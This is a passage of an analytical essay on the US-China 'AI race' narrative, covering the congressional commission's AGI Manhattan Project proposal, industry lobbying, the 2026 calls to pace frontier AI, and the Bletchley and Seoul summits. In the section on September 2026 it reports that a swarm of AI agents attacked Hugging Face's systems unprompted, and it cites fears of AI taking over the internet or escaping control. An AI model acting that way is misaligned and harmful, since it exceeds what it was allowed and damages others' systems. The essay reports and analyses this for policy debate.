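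Politicians were already talking about a race in 2023, but some used it to argue for regulation. In a speech that June, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned that China might overtake the United States and write the rules for AI. He was launching a framework for legislation and cited China as a reason to write American rules soon, whereas by 2025 Cruz was citing it as a reason to write fewer. The two Senate hearings took place in different committees under chairmen of different parties, which partly explains the contrast. But the new tone wasn't confined to Cruz's committee. At a 2025 House hearing on data centers and electricity, called "America's AI Moonshot," the Republican Gary Palmer said that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence."

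### The commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024, six months before Cruz's hearing, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that it "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability."

The commission attached two measures to the recommendation. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. A company assured of several years of government payments can build things that it wouldn't build on a one-year contract. Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of two ratings that the government uses to put its orders ahead of other customers' orders.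 A supplier with too few chips or transformers to fill every order would have to fill the DX orders first. The recommendation includes no dollar amount or deadline.

These measures are milder than the name suggests. The original Manhattan Project was a secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, whereas the commission would have paid existing companies and given them priority for supplies. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program were both "contracts with industry," and much of the work was done that way. But the commission's recommendation cited the program that led to the destruction of two Japanese cities rather than the one that put men on the moon, and a foreign government deciding how worried to be would notice that choice.

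AGI was also a small part of the commission's work. Only one of its six public hearings that year was specifically about emerging technologies. MeriTalk, which covers technology in government, counted six recommendations on technological competition with China. Besides the Manhattan Project proposal for AGI, they dealt with subjects such as biotechnology, quantum technology and humanoid robots.

### Whether the commission showed that China was racing

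Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters when the report came out that "China is racing towards AGI." The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for evidence of this and found none. The report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommend an American race to build it.

The report does describe close competition more broadly. A passage quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* says the two countries are "neck and neck," with the leader varying by technology. The commission also pointed to China's investments in civilian and military AI. This supports the claim that China competes hard, but a country can invest heavily in factory robots and military software without trying to build AGI.

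Lovely also examined the source of the 2030 goal that Cruz would later cite, a development plan that China's State Council published in 2017. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the value of the country's AI industry in 2030, which Lovely converted to about $190 billion. A commercial forecast already put the Chinese market at $155 billion in 2030, so the target looked to Lovely like a plan for ordinary industrial growth. He also listed technical mistakes in the report, such as references to "ChatGPT-3," a product that never existed, and a description of the company OpenAI as "a closed model."

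The mistakes are embarrassing, but they have no bearing on what China was doing. A plan from 2017 also can't show what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024, and Lovely didn't claim to have proved that China was not racing. His strongest point is that a commission whose job is to study China based its first recommendation on a claim about China and published nothing to support the claim.

Kuiken's account suggests that the commission was not relying on secret evidence, although it received classified briefings and puts some of its findings in a classified annex. He told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to "assume" that China's progress might surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought. His public case was also conditional. At a hearing reported by The Washington Times (2024), he said that "if the Chinese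 government were to get there first," the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage."

This precautionary argument has some force. If the prize is as large as Kuiken believes, proof may arrive too late to be useful, and DeepSeek's success soon after the report surprised many people. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios that he would worry more about a complacent America "asleep at the switch" than about too little regulation. But someone who reasons this way will recommend a race whether or not China is racing, so the recommendation is not evidence that China is racing. Officials in Beijing who read that an American commission wants a Manhattan Project might also decide to assume the worst.

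Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans dozens. By then the warnings had helped justify a large military buildup.

Kuiken also had to answer the worry that people could lose control of AGI. He told Axios that there were risks along the way, but that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. His answer addresses which government should control AGI, but not the danger that no government would. The United States could face that danger even if it won the race, and Rendall and colleagues consider it new compared with earlier arms races.

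Lovely complained that one report lacked evidence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a broader attack in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), whose title describes the race itself as a fiction. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites it among works disputing the arms race narrative and its zero-sum logic. Such a fiction is dangerous because governments can make it true by acting on it, and a program like the commission's would have been a large step toward a real race.

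### From the proposal to the Genesis Mission

Congress was slow to take up the proposal. In early 2025, Axios found commissioners still circulating the report among lawmakers, who were busy with the budget.

That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that again invoked the Manhattan Project, calling for a national effort of comparable urgency and ambition. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, and to use them to train AI models for research and to automate experiments.

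Apart from the comparison, this has little in common with what the commission recommended. The commission wanted Congress to fund AI companies in a race to AGI. Trump told an existing department to use AI to speed up science and did not make acquiring AGI the goal. The department still depended on Congress for funds. The laboratories were already working with AI companies. At the May hearing, Altman said they were the only outside organization to which OpenAI had given a copy of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

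A foreign government that expected an American crash program because of the words "Manhattan Project" would therefore have been wrong twice. But the lack of such a program was not a sign of restraint, because American companies were trying to build AGI with or without money from Congress. Altman told the same senators in writing that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's time in office, and he described Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure with private partners.

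### Whether race language weakens rules and agreements

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* claims that race language restrains US lawmakers who might otherwise regulate AI, and that it reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle."

Good evidence supports the first claim. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, he dismissed its requirements as a threat to American technological leadership. A few months later, the House voted for the moratorium on state AI laws. But the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, which is hard to explain if fear of China overrides every other concern. Lawmakers who want to beat China will still regulate AI when they can see the victims. At the hearing on winning the race, Klobuchar celebrated the Take It Down Act, which she had written with Cruz and both chambers had just passed. The bill targets the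 sharing of intimate images without consent, including images made with AI.

Congress also failed to pass a general AI law in 2023 and 2024, when lawmakers of both parties said they wanted rules. Cantwell reminded her colleagues that seven of the committee's bills had stalled at the end of 2024. So race language can't be the only cause. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* says the race argument persists because technology companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. If so, companies would have opposed regulation anyway and given another reason. Talk of China probably made their case easier to win, especially on licensing, but it is hard to say by how much.

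The article also disputes the assumptions behind the argument, beginning with the idea that a lead in AI lasts. It reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that a few months of extra speed are not worth a permanent loss of safety. At the hearing, Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, used a similar fact to support the opposite conclusion. She said the lead was down to about six months, then asked Altman how a patchwork of state laws would affect it. They disagree about whether the race has a finish line. If it does, a six-month lead could decide the outcome, but otherwise the lead would matter much less.

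A second assumption is that rules slow companies down. Altman told the senators that OpenAI's new products often reach Europe late because of the approval process there. Smith, though, described a drawback of having no rules. The United States never passed a national privacy law and Europe passed two, so most American companies of any size now follow European privacy law even at home. "You cannot be in the game if you do nothing," Smith said. Neither example concerns the testing of frontier models for dangerous abilities, which was the summits' main business.

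The claim about agreements abroad is weaker, because the dates don't fit it well. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations had no means of enforcement, even though governments wrote them while the Biden administration was adding safeguards at home. A text that had to satisfy more than two dozen governments, including China's at Bletchley, was likely to be vague regardless of what American senators said.

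Race language could still have limited what American negotiators sought. In Putnam's terms, senators who have promised to win a race leave a small win-set for any treaty that limits American AI. A negotiator who expects to lose the vote won't propose the treaty. Such influence leaves almost no trace in the record, so it is hard to confirm or rule out.

The Biden administration might have held back even without pressure from senators. In his farewell address in January 2025, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes, Biden warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards and insisted that America, "not China," must lead the world in developing it. The president whose delegates endorsed the summit texts thus used race language too, as Congress, the commission and companies did. He mentioned no conflict between safeguards and American leadership.

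### A bill to stop racing

The Democrats who pushed back at the 2025 hearing mostly argued about the terms on which America should race. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed stopping the race with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain listed precursor traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee the technology. It has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

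An American law would not stop Chinese companies, and in the prisoner's dilemma the country that holds back alone does worst. That is a much weaker argument against an American pause if nobody can control such a system, because the country that builds one first may also be the first to lose control of it. In that case, a pause would be useful even if China ignored it, because it would remove one of the two most likely sources of the disaster. A ban would still work far better with China's agreement, because China is the other likely source.

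The bill is weak evidence of American intentions for the same reason the commission's proposal is. Two members of Congress give up little by introducing a bill, just as twelve commissioners can recommend a Manhattan Project that they will never have to fund. A foreign government that reads the 2024 recommendation as a sign that the United States intends to race would have to read the 2026 bill as a sign that the United States intends to stop.

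## The companies' case for "democratic AI"

Sanders and Casar's bill would forbid much of what American AI companies had spent years urging Washington to speed up. The companies called their goal "democratic AI," meaning AI led by the United States and its allies rather than by authoritarian states. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the case in The Washington Post in July 2024, under the line *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*. He argued that there were two possible outcomes and "no third option." Either the United States and its allies would build AI that spreads its benefits, or governments with other values would use AI to cement and expand their power.

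### Only two possible winners

The companies argue that advanced AI will give great economic and military power to whoever leads in it. In their view, either democracies or authoritarian states will lead, and an authoritarian lead would be far worse. They say the United States can stay ahead only if its companies build faster, so the government should help them get electricity, computing power and foreign customers, and should regulate them lightly.

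The companies' argument depends most on the claim that there are only two possible leaders. That claim leaves out a world in which the two countries stay roughly level and neither can dominate, an agreement between them, and AI that neither controls. If any of these is realistic, "build faster or lose" is a false choice.

In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, makes several of these objections to a later essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a country would be leading in. China could have AI at work in more factories and hospitals while an American company had the best model. Producing drones also takes more than a better model, because somebody still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers. Bauschard's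 sharpest complaint is that Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but assumes when he discusses China that AI will remain an obedient tool of governments.

Even if a lead is decisive and the leader stays in control, the country in front doesn't have to build faster. It can also protect its lead by slowing its rival or by making its own models harder to steal. The value of a lead doesn't justify light regulation either, because a law that forced companies to guard their models better would help to preserve the lead.

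OpenAI also uses the word "democratic" somewhat loosely. In its proposals to the White House for an AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) listed the principles behind democratic AI as free markets, freedom for developers and users who follow safety standards, and preventing governments from using AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states. The list doesn't mention elections. OpenAI wanted the best access to American technology to go to allies and to other countries that committed to these principles, so a country wouldn't have to be a democracy to qualify.

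### What each version asked of the government

Altman's requests in his 2024 article were fairly modest: strong security for American models, public-private partnerships to build infrastructure, and a clearer policy on selling AI abroad. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* also lists a request for new global models for AI. On that point, Altman wrote that setting worldwide norms would require engaging with China and keeping up a dialogue, so his article was less absolute than its most famous sentence. But his tone was urgent. In an interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" and complained that Washington wasn't taking the matter seriously enough.

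Amodei published his version that October in the essay "Machines of Loving Grace." He called it an "entente," after the alliances of the early twentieth century, and credited the idea to a draft from the research organization RAND. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes a plan in which allied countries would build AI quickly while denying their rivals the necessary chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in exchange for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a superior AI-equipped military. Amodei wrote that the aim was for adversaries to eventually conclude that they would do better to give up competing.

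This strategy leaves room for an agreement with China, but only one that China's present rulers could hardly accept. It also fits awkwardly with OpenAI's principles, because holding military superiority over a country until it changes its politics looks much like coercing it. The physicist Max Tegmark, a critic of racing, observed that the strategy was nonetheless catching on in national security, AI safety and technology circles in the United States and allied countries.

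OpenAI's March 2025 submission is the most detailed version of this case and the harshest on China. The company asked for federal protection from state AI laws, citing its count of 781 AI-related state bills that year. In return, companies would work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis," perhaps through a reimagined AI Safety Institute. OpenAI also asked that training models on copyrighted material remain legal, and said that otherwise "the race for AI is effectively over."

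Then it sorted the world into three tiers. Countries in the top tier would face few limits on American technology. Those in the second, which had let restricted chips leak, would face tighter security rules. The third tier, China and a small group of countries aligned with it, would be barred from democratic AI altogether. American diplomats would also coordinate global bans on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, including Huawei's chips.

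Some of the requests have only a distant connection to China. OpenAI suggested letting families spend tax-advantaged college savings on training to become electricians or heating technicians. It also wanted gas turbines and transformers for data centers to count as priority orders under the Defense Production Act, much as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had proposed for AI supplies. OpenAI did not propose an agreement with China, or even talks, anywhere in its 15 pages.

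The investor Marc Andreessen and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made blunter statements. Andreessen wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance." The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Wang bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War." A code in the ad linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

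| Statement | What the government should do | Room for agreement with China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's essay | Avoid AI safety regulation | None proposed | Transformer |
| Altman, July 2024 | Help secure models, build infrastructure and sell AI abroad | Some: dialogue about global norms | Altman; GZERO Media |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Build quickly with allies and keep chips from rivals | Only on the allies' terms | Transformer |
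| Wang, January 2025 | Adopt a plan to win the "AI War" | None in the slogan, which presents a war | Transformer |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Override state laws, protect training on copyrighted work, speed up construction and buy more AI | None proposed; China barred from American systems | OpenAI |

The five agree on the opponent but much less on the remedy. Amodei wanted above all to stop the sale of chips, while Andreessen wanted to stop regulation. Nvidia, which makes the chips, reached the opposite conclusion to Amodei's and told the government that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world." Because the same argument can support both selling chips to a rival and withholding them, it isn't much help to a government deciding what to do.

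### How the argument spread through Washington

Transformer's article, which draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the writer who called the race a dangerous fiction, traces the companies' use of China as an argument back to 2017, the year of Beijing's AI development plan. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials that year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." In 2024, the congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for the United States.

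Companies then used the argument whenever Congress or a state threatened to regulate them. In 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024, Andreessen's firm funded a website claiming that California's safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI." In 2025, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements making a similar case and opposed a patchwork of state laws. That August, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million and promised to oppose policies that would help China gain AI superiority.

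Defense contractors used the argument to ask for spending. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Transformer lists such warnings alongside contracts that followed or accompanied them, including a $249 million Pentagon deal for Scale in 2022 and up to $10 billion in contracts for the software company Palantir. The contracts show a motive for the warnings, but they don't show that the warnings won the contracts, and the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI.

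The history of chip controls fits the lobbying story least well. Biden's October 2022 controls owed much to officials and researchers who thought AGI might be near, several of whom had worked at the research center CSET. Big technology companies weren't the obvious winners, and the industry group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft later opposed tightening the controls. Transformer discloses that its main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, had paid for work at CSET and RAND and once gave OpenAI $30 million. So the belief in a race had at least two sources, commercial interests and a circle of people worried about AGI. The article is more persuasive about how companies exploited the belief than about where it came from.

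Its evidence about China bears on the claim that either America or China must win. The AI+ Initiative, China's main AI plan, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on putting AI to use across the economy. In a five-year plan released in March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led push for AGI would require. Executives at DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba do say they want to build AGI, but they are working with much less money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI.

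### The companies' reply

A Chinese government that doesn't want AGI could still use very capable AI for surveillance, cyberattacks or war. The companies' better arguments therefore concern what China could do with more chips, whatever its leaders currently intend. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology in Biden's White House before joining Anthropic, made this argument to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, calling access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025).

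By July 2026 Anthropic was complaining that Chinese rivals were catching up, partly through unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If a competitor can copy much of what a leader has built, speed alone won't keep the leader ahead for long. This supports Anthropic's case for tighter controls better than it supports OpenAI's case for lighter rules.

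Anthropic has also given up some business for its position. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned from China or other restricted regions, wherever they operate. Four months later, when the Trump administration was about to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to Chinese buyers, Amodei publicly criticized the decision, which a firm seeking only the White House's favor would not have done. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), he compared the decision to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea."

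But a chip shortage would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the policy serves the company whether or not its fears are sincere. A better test is whether the company supports a measure that would help it without making anyone safer. In July 2026, Amodei opposed such a measure, a possible ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In a statement published by Anthropic, he wrote that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition" but would do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This is decent evidence that, at least at Anthropic, the security concern is more than a cover for protectionism.

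Anthropic also argues that a lead makes agreement easier. Of its two scenarios for 2028, it considers engagement with China on safety more likely to succeed in the one where America has defended its advantage in computing power, presumably because a rival with no hope of catching up has more to gain from a deal. But a rival might also act before the gap becomes permanent. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by the research group FP Analytics that Beijing, if it thought American companies were close to AGI, could move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort. Patell and Guest modeled this danger, in which fear of a decisive advantage provokes an attack. A lead helps diplomacy only if the other side believes the leader won't use it to destroy them, and the entente's military "stick" makes that hard to believe.

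### What the companies promised abroad

In May 2024, two months before Altman wrote that there was no third option, OpenAI, Anthropic and 14 other companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Each company promised to assess its most capable models for severe risks and to decide what level of risk would be intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Each company also promised to publish its policy before the Paris summit.

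One of the 16 was Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer that accepted the same safety promises as its American rivals, although China's government endorsed neither of the main texts at Seoul. This was a small example of the cooperation that Altman's two-way choice left little room for.

The commitments are compatible with racing, since each company could develop AI as fast as it liked up to a threshold it chose itself, and nobody could punish it for breaking its promise. The conflict arises past that threshold, because the promise to stop made no exception for a company whose Chinese rival was about to take the lead. Anyone who thinks an authoritarian victory is the worst possible outcome has a strong reason to want that exception.

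In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, OpenAI asked Washington to push back against foreign rules. Its submission quoted Vice President Vance's summit speech with approval and urged the government to encourage "pro-growth safety and security policies" among regulators worldwide and to keep "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright regimes on American firms. That December, Chhabra told senators that AI companies had a responsibility to put America's national security first.

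On September 23, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, briefed the United Nations Security Council, where China has a permanent seat, on the risks of AI. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), OpenAI also issued a statement that week calling on governments worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing warnings about AI threats. The company hadn't asked for such channels in March 2025. The call was consistent with its earlier wish to shut China out of American AI, because warning a rival about a dangerous model doesn't require selling it chips.

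### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Eleven days before that briefing, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow the rate at which it makes models more capable, the opposite of what companies usually concluded from the race. His first reason was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which could advance faster than people's ability to control it. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

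His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which might require an antitrust exemption. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with some way to verify compliance.

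This plan keeps the old argument as a limit on how far anyone may slow down. Amodei agreed with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world," in a passage quoted by Bauschard. Under the plan, democracies could therefore slow down only by as much as they were ahead. In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. He also called for action against smuggling and China's remote use of foreign data centers, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reports that he expected such measures to widen America's lead significantly over three to five years.

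In Amodei's scheme, chip controls give America more time to slow down for safety. In an example with invented numbers, America starts 6 months ahead, with progress measured in months of work at today's pace. If China makes 48 months of progress over the next four years, America can make 42 and still finish level, which leaves 6 months for safety. If chip controls cut China's pace by a quarter, China makes only 36 months of progress, so America needs only 30 and has 18 months for safety.

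The plan's weakness is that the time needed to make AI safe doesn't depend on the size of America's lead. If the safety work takes 24 months, even the chip controls won't give America enough time. It would have to deploy AI it didn't trust, accept second place, or persuade China to slow down too. The plan may therefore depend most on its last step, coordination with China, and the chip controls that give America time for the earlier steps are likely to make that one harder. The Toda Peace Institute objected that a coalition of democracies alone can't govern risks of this size, and proposed a United Nations process on verification.

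Still, the September essay moved somewhat away from the entente. In June, The Decoder had called another Amodei essay "Cold War logic in AI clothing," with democracies cooperating behind export controls. The September essay kept the export controls but treated China as a government to coordinate with even if it did not first become a democracy. Amodei kept both positions in November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and describing the plan's last step as coordinating with China on safety while maintaining export controls.

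Altman backed pacing on the day that Amodei's essay appeared and set out his own view soon afterwards. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes Altman as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." "American competitive pressure" could mean the pressure that American companies put on one another or the pressure that America faces from China. *奥特曼：控制AI开发不等于停止 美国竞争压力再大也不能鲁莽行事* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, uses the second meaning and presents Altman as dismissing any competitive pressure the United States might face.

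On that reading, Altman went further than Amodei, because he did not specify a Chinese lead at which caution would have to end. He also warned against letting any single country or laboratory accumulate outsized power, which is hard to reconcile with his 2024 call for an American-led coalition to prevail. He said companies most clearly needed Washington's help with international coordination.

Altman was vaguer about what would change. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI had begun to write "safety cases," explicit arguments that a training run is safe, before runs it expected to make a model much more capable. Altman saw no need to wait for Congress or an antitrust exemption, and insisted that pacing did not mean stopping. Investors took the calls for a slowdown seriously. On the Monday after Altman's posts, shares in SoftBank, a major OpenAI investor, fell 13 percent in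 Tokyo.

Three weeks later, Altman said the benefits of going ahead justified accepting some risk of misuse, scams and hacks. Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, presents this as resistance to Anthropic's call for slower development. On November 30, Altman asked for limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people, while calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI." Hours earlier, Amodei had announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment.

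A six-week delay is a real disadvantage for a company in a close contest, and it is better evidence of restraint than an essay. But it is much shorter than any lead Amodei would want to protect, so it can't show what Anthropic would do if a Chinese company drew level. Altman has rejected competition as an excuse for recklessness but hasn't said which models he would hold back. Amodei has said he would stop slowing down if China caught up.

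## What the United States signed and announced at Bletchley and Seoul

At Seoul, 16 companies promised to hold back any model whose risks they couldn't keep below a level they had set. The American government made no commitment that specific at either summit. Its officials endorsed general statements about danger, announced an institute to test AI models, and agreed to link it with similar institutes abroad. They also talked about American leadership, sometimes in the same speech.

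### An order signed two days before Bletchley

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order required AI developers to share safety results with the government, according to the BBC's *US announces 'strongest global action yet' on AI safety*. Biden also used the order to commission a national security memorandum on AI, which he signed a year later.

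Verfassungsblog's *Biden, Bletchley, and the emerging international law of AI* (2023) treats the timing of Biden's executive order on AI as more interesting than its contents. Biden signed the order two days before Bletchley and four days after a plenary session of the Council of Europe committee that was negotiating an AI treaty. American officials could therefore arrive in Britain with their own rules to point to. The White House fact sheet on the vice president's trip, *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), said that her announcements showed American leadership on AI and built on the order.

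Kamala Harris had been blunter at the signing, saying, "When it comes to AI, America is a global leader," and that it could build a global consensus as no other country could. A Financial Times column reposted by Today in the Markets described this as a declaration that the United States meant to remain the world's technological hegemon and write its own rules. That reading is harsh, but two days later in London, Harris said that American policies should "serve as a model for global policy."

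The order is better evidence of the administration's intentions than the declaration its delegates endorsed that week. It required American companies to report test results, while the declaration placed no duty on them. A government that only wanted to look concerned at Bletchley could have skipped the order. Still, reporting a test result is a much smaller burden for a company than withholding a model. The order was also easy to undo, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

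### What Harris meant by safety

Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on November 1, the summit's first day, and was due at the summit the next day. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she said that cyberattacks and biological weapons made with AI could endanger humanity's existence. She argued that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk," including harm AI was already causing. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition.

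Britain had called the summit mainly to discuss frontier AI, so this was a polite disagreement with the host. The United States could deal with a biased insurance algorithm without help from China or any other government, but a pathogen designed with AI could spread from any country to any other. Harris was asking for action on both kinds of danger, but only the kind that crosses borders gave her a strong reason to seek an agreement with a rival.

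She spoke of working with "allies and partners," the G7 and the United Nations, and didn't mention China or a race. She announced that 30 countries had joined an American statement on the responsible military use of AI. She called the companies' existing voluntary commitments a first step and asked for legislation, arguing that without strong oversight some technology companies put profit ahead of public safety. She also said that making governments choose between protecting the public and advancing innovation was a "false choice." Senator Cruz framed his 2025 hearing around a similar choice.

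### The Bletchley text and China's endorsement

In a declaration published by the UK government, the governments at Bletchley warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional." They said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they acknowledged that people might fail to keep AI aligned with what they intended. They called many of the risks "inherently international in nature," resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, and agreed to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, which did not mention competition between countries.

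China's presence was controversial in Britain. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that former prime minister Liz Truss criticized her successor, Rishi Sunak, for inviting China. Sunak answered that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

At the opening session, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo shared a stage with Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, she said that "even as nations compete vigorously," they had to look for "global solutions to global problems." She recalled that the superpowers had cooperated in the nuclear age and called for global coordination on AI safety. Two weeks earlier, her department had tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China. Raimondo acknowledged the competition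 to a foreign audience, which counts against the idea that the administration showed the world only its cooperative side.

Two of the experts Henshall interviewed disagreed about whether a country can do both at once. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security thought anyone who saw the two countries coming together had missed the larger picture, in which the United States had declared something close to economic war on China. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a counterexample, since Washington and Moscow both supported it despite bad relations. Drexel doubted that even narrow cooperation would work, because American diplomats complain that China puts its wider contest with the United States ahead of shared problems.

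Trager's precedent shows that hostile governments can cooperate, but the treaty mainly kept nuclear weapons away from other countries while both superpowers went on building their own. It is therefore a better model for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists than for persuading two leading developers to slow down. Raimondo's remarks fit the narrower aim, since she wanted every country to prevent misuse and keep dangerous AI out of "the wrong hands" but did not suggest that the United States would limit what it built.

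Accounts differ on how far China's inclusion went. According to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), Wu also attended closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, though nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* states that China was invited only to the ministerial meeting. China does not appear in the statement on safety testing that the UK government issued on the second day for ten countries, the European Union and a group of companies. The United States had agreed with China on a description of AI's dangers but discussed how to test for them mostly with allies.

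### Announcing the American institute

American officials announced the new AI Safety Institute three times on November 1. Harris said the administration had established it, while Raimondo told the summit that the United States "will create" it. The Commerce Department's announcement, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), also used the future tense. The institute would be part of NIST, the government's standards agency, and would develop standards for testing models and give researchers a place to examine emerging risks. Raimondo also committed it to a formal partnership with the institute that Britain was launching.

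Raimondo's press release statement for Americans and her speech to foreign delegates differed in emphasis. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's release, she praised Biden for making the country "a global leader on innovative, safe, and responsible AI," a phrase she left out at Bletchley. But she told both audiences about standards that would serve "the common good," and the department openly promised in the release to work with foreign institutes.

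Raimondo also described the executive order a little more gently than Harris did. She said it directed her department "to ask" frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, whereas Harris told her London audience that developers would be "required" to submit test results. A delegate who heard only Raimondo might have thought disclosure was optional.

Unlike a declaration, an institute needs a budget every year, but in November 2023 this one was only an announcement.

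### Two meetings and three texts at Seoul

Sunak and South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired a video meeting of leaders on May 21, 2024. Ten countries and the European Union endorsed the Seoul Declaration that day. These were the same eleven parties as in the Bletchley statement on testing, including the United States but not China. According to CSIS, China was not invited to the leaders' session, so its absence from the declaration is not evidence that it refused to endorse it. The leaders also committed to "protect and promote democratic values," a phrase that Beijing would have had trouble endorsing.

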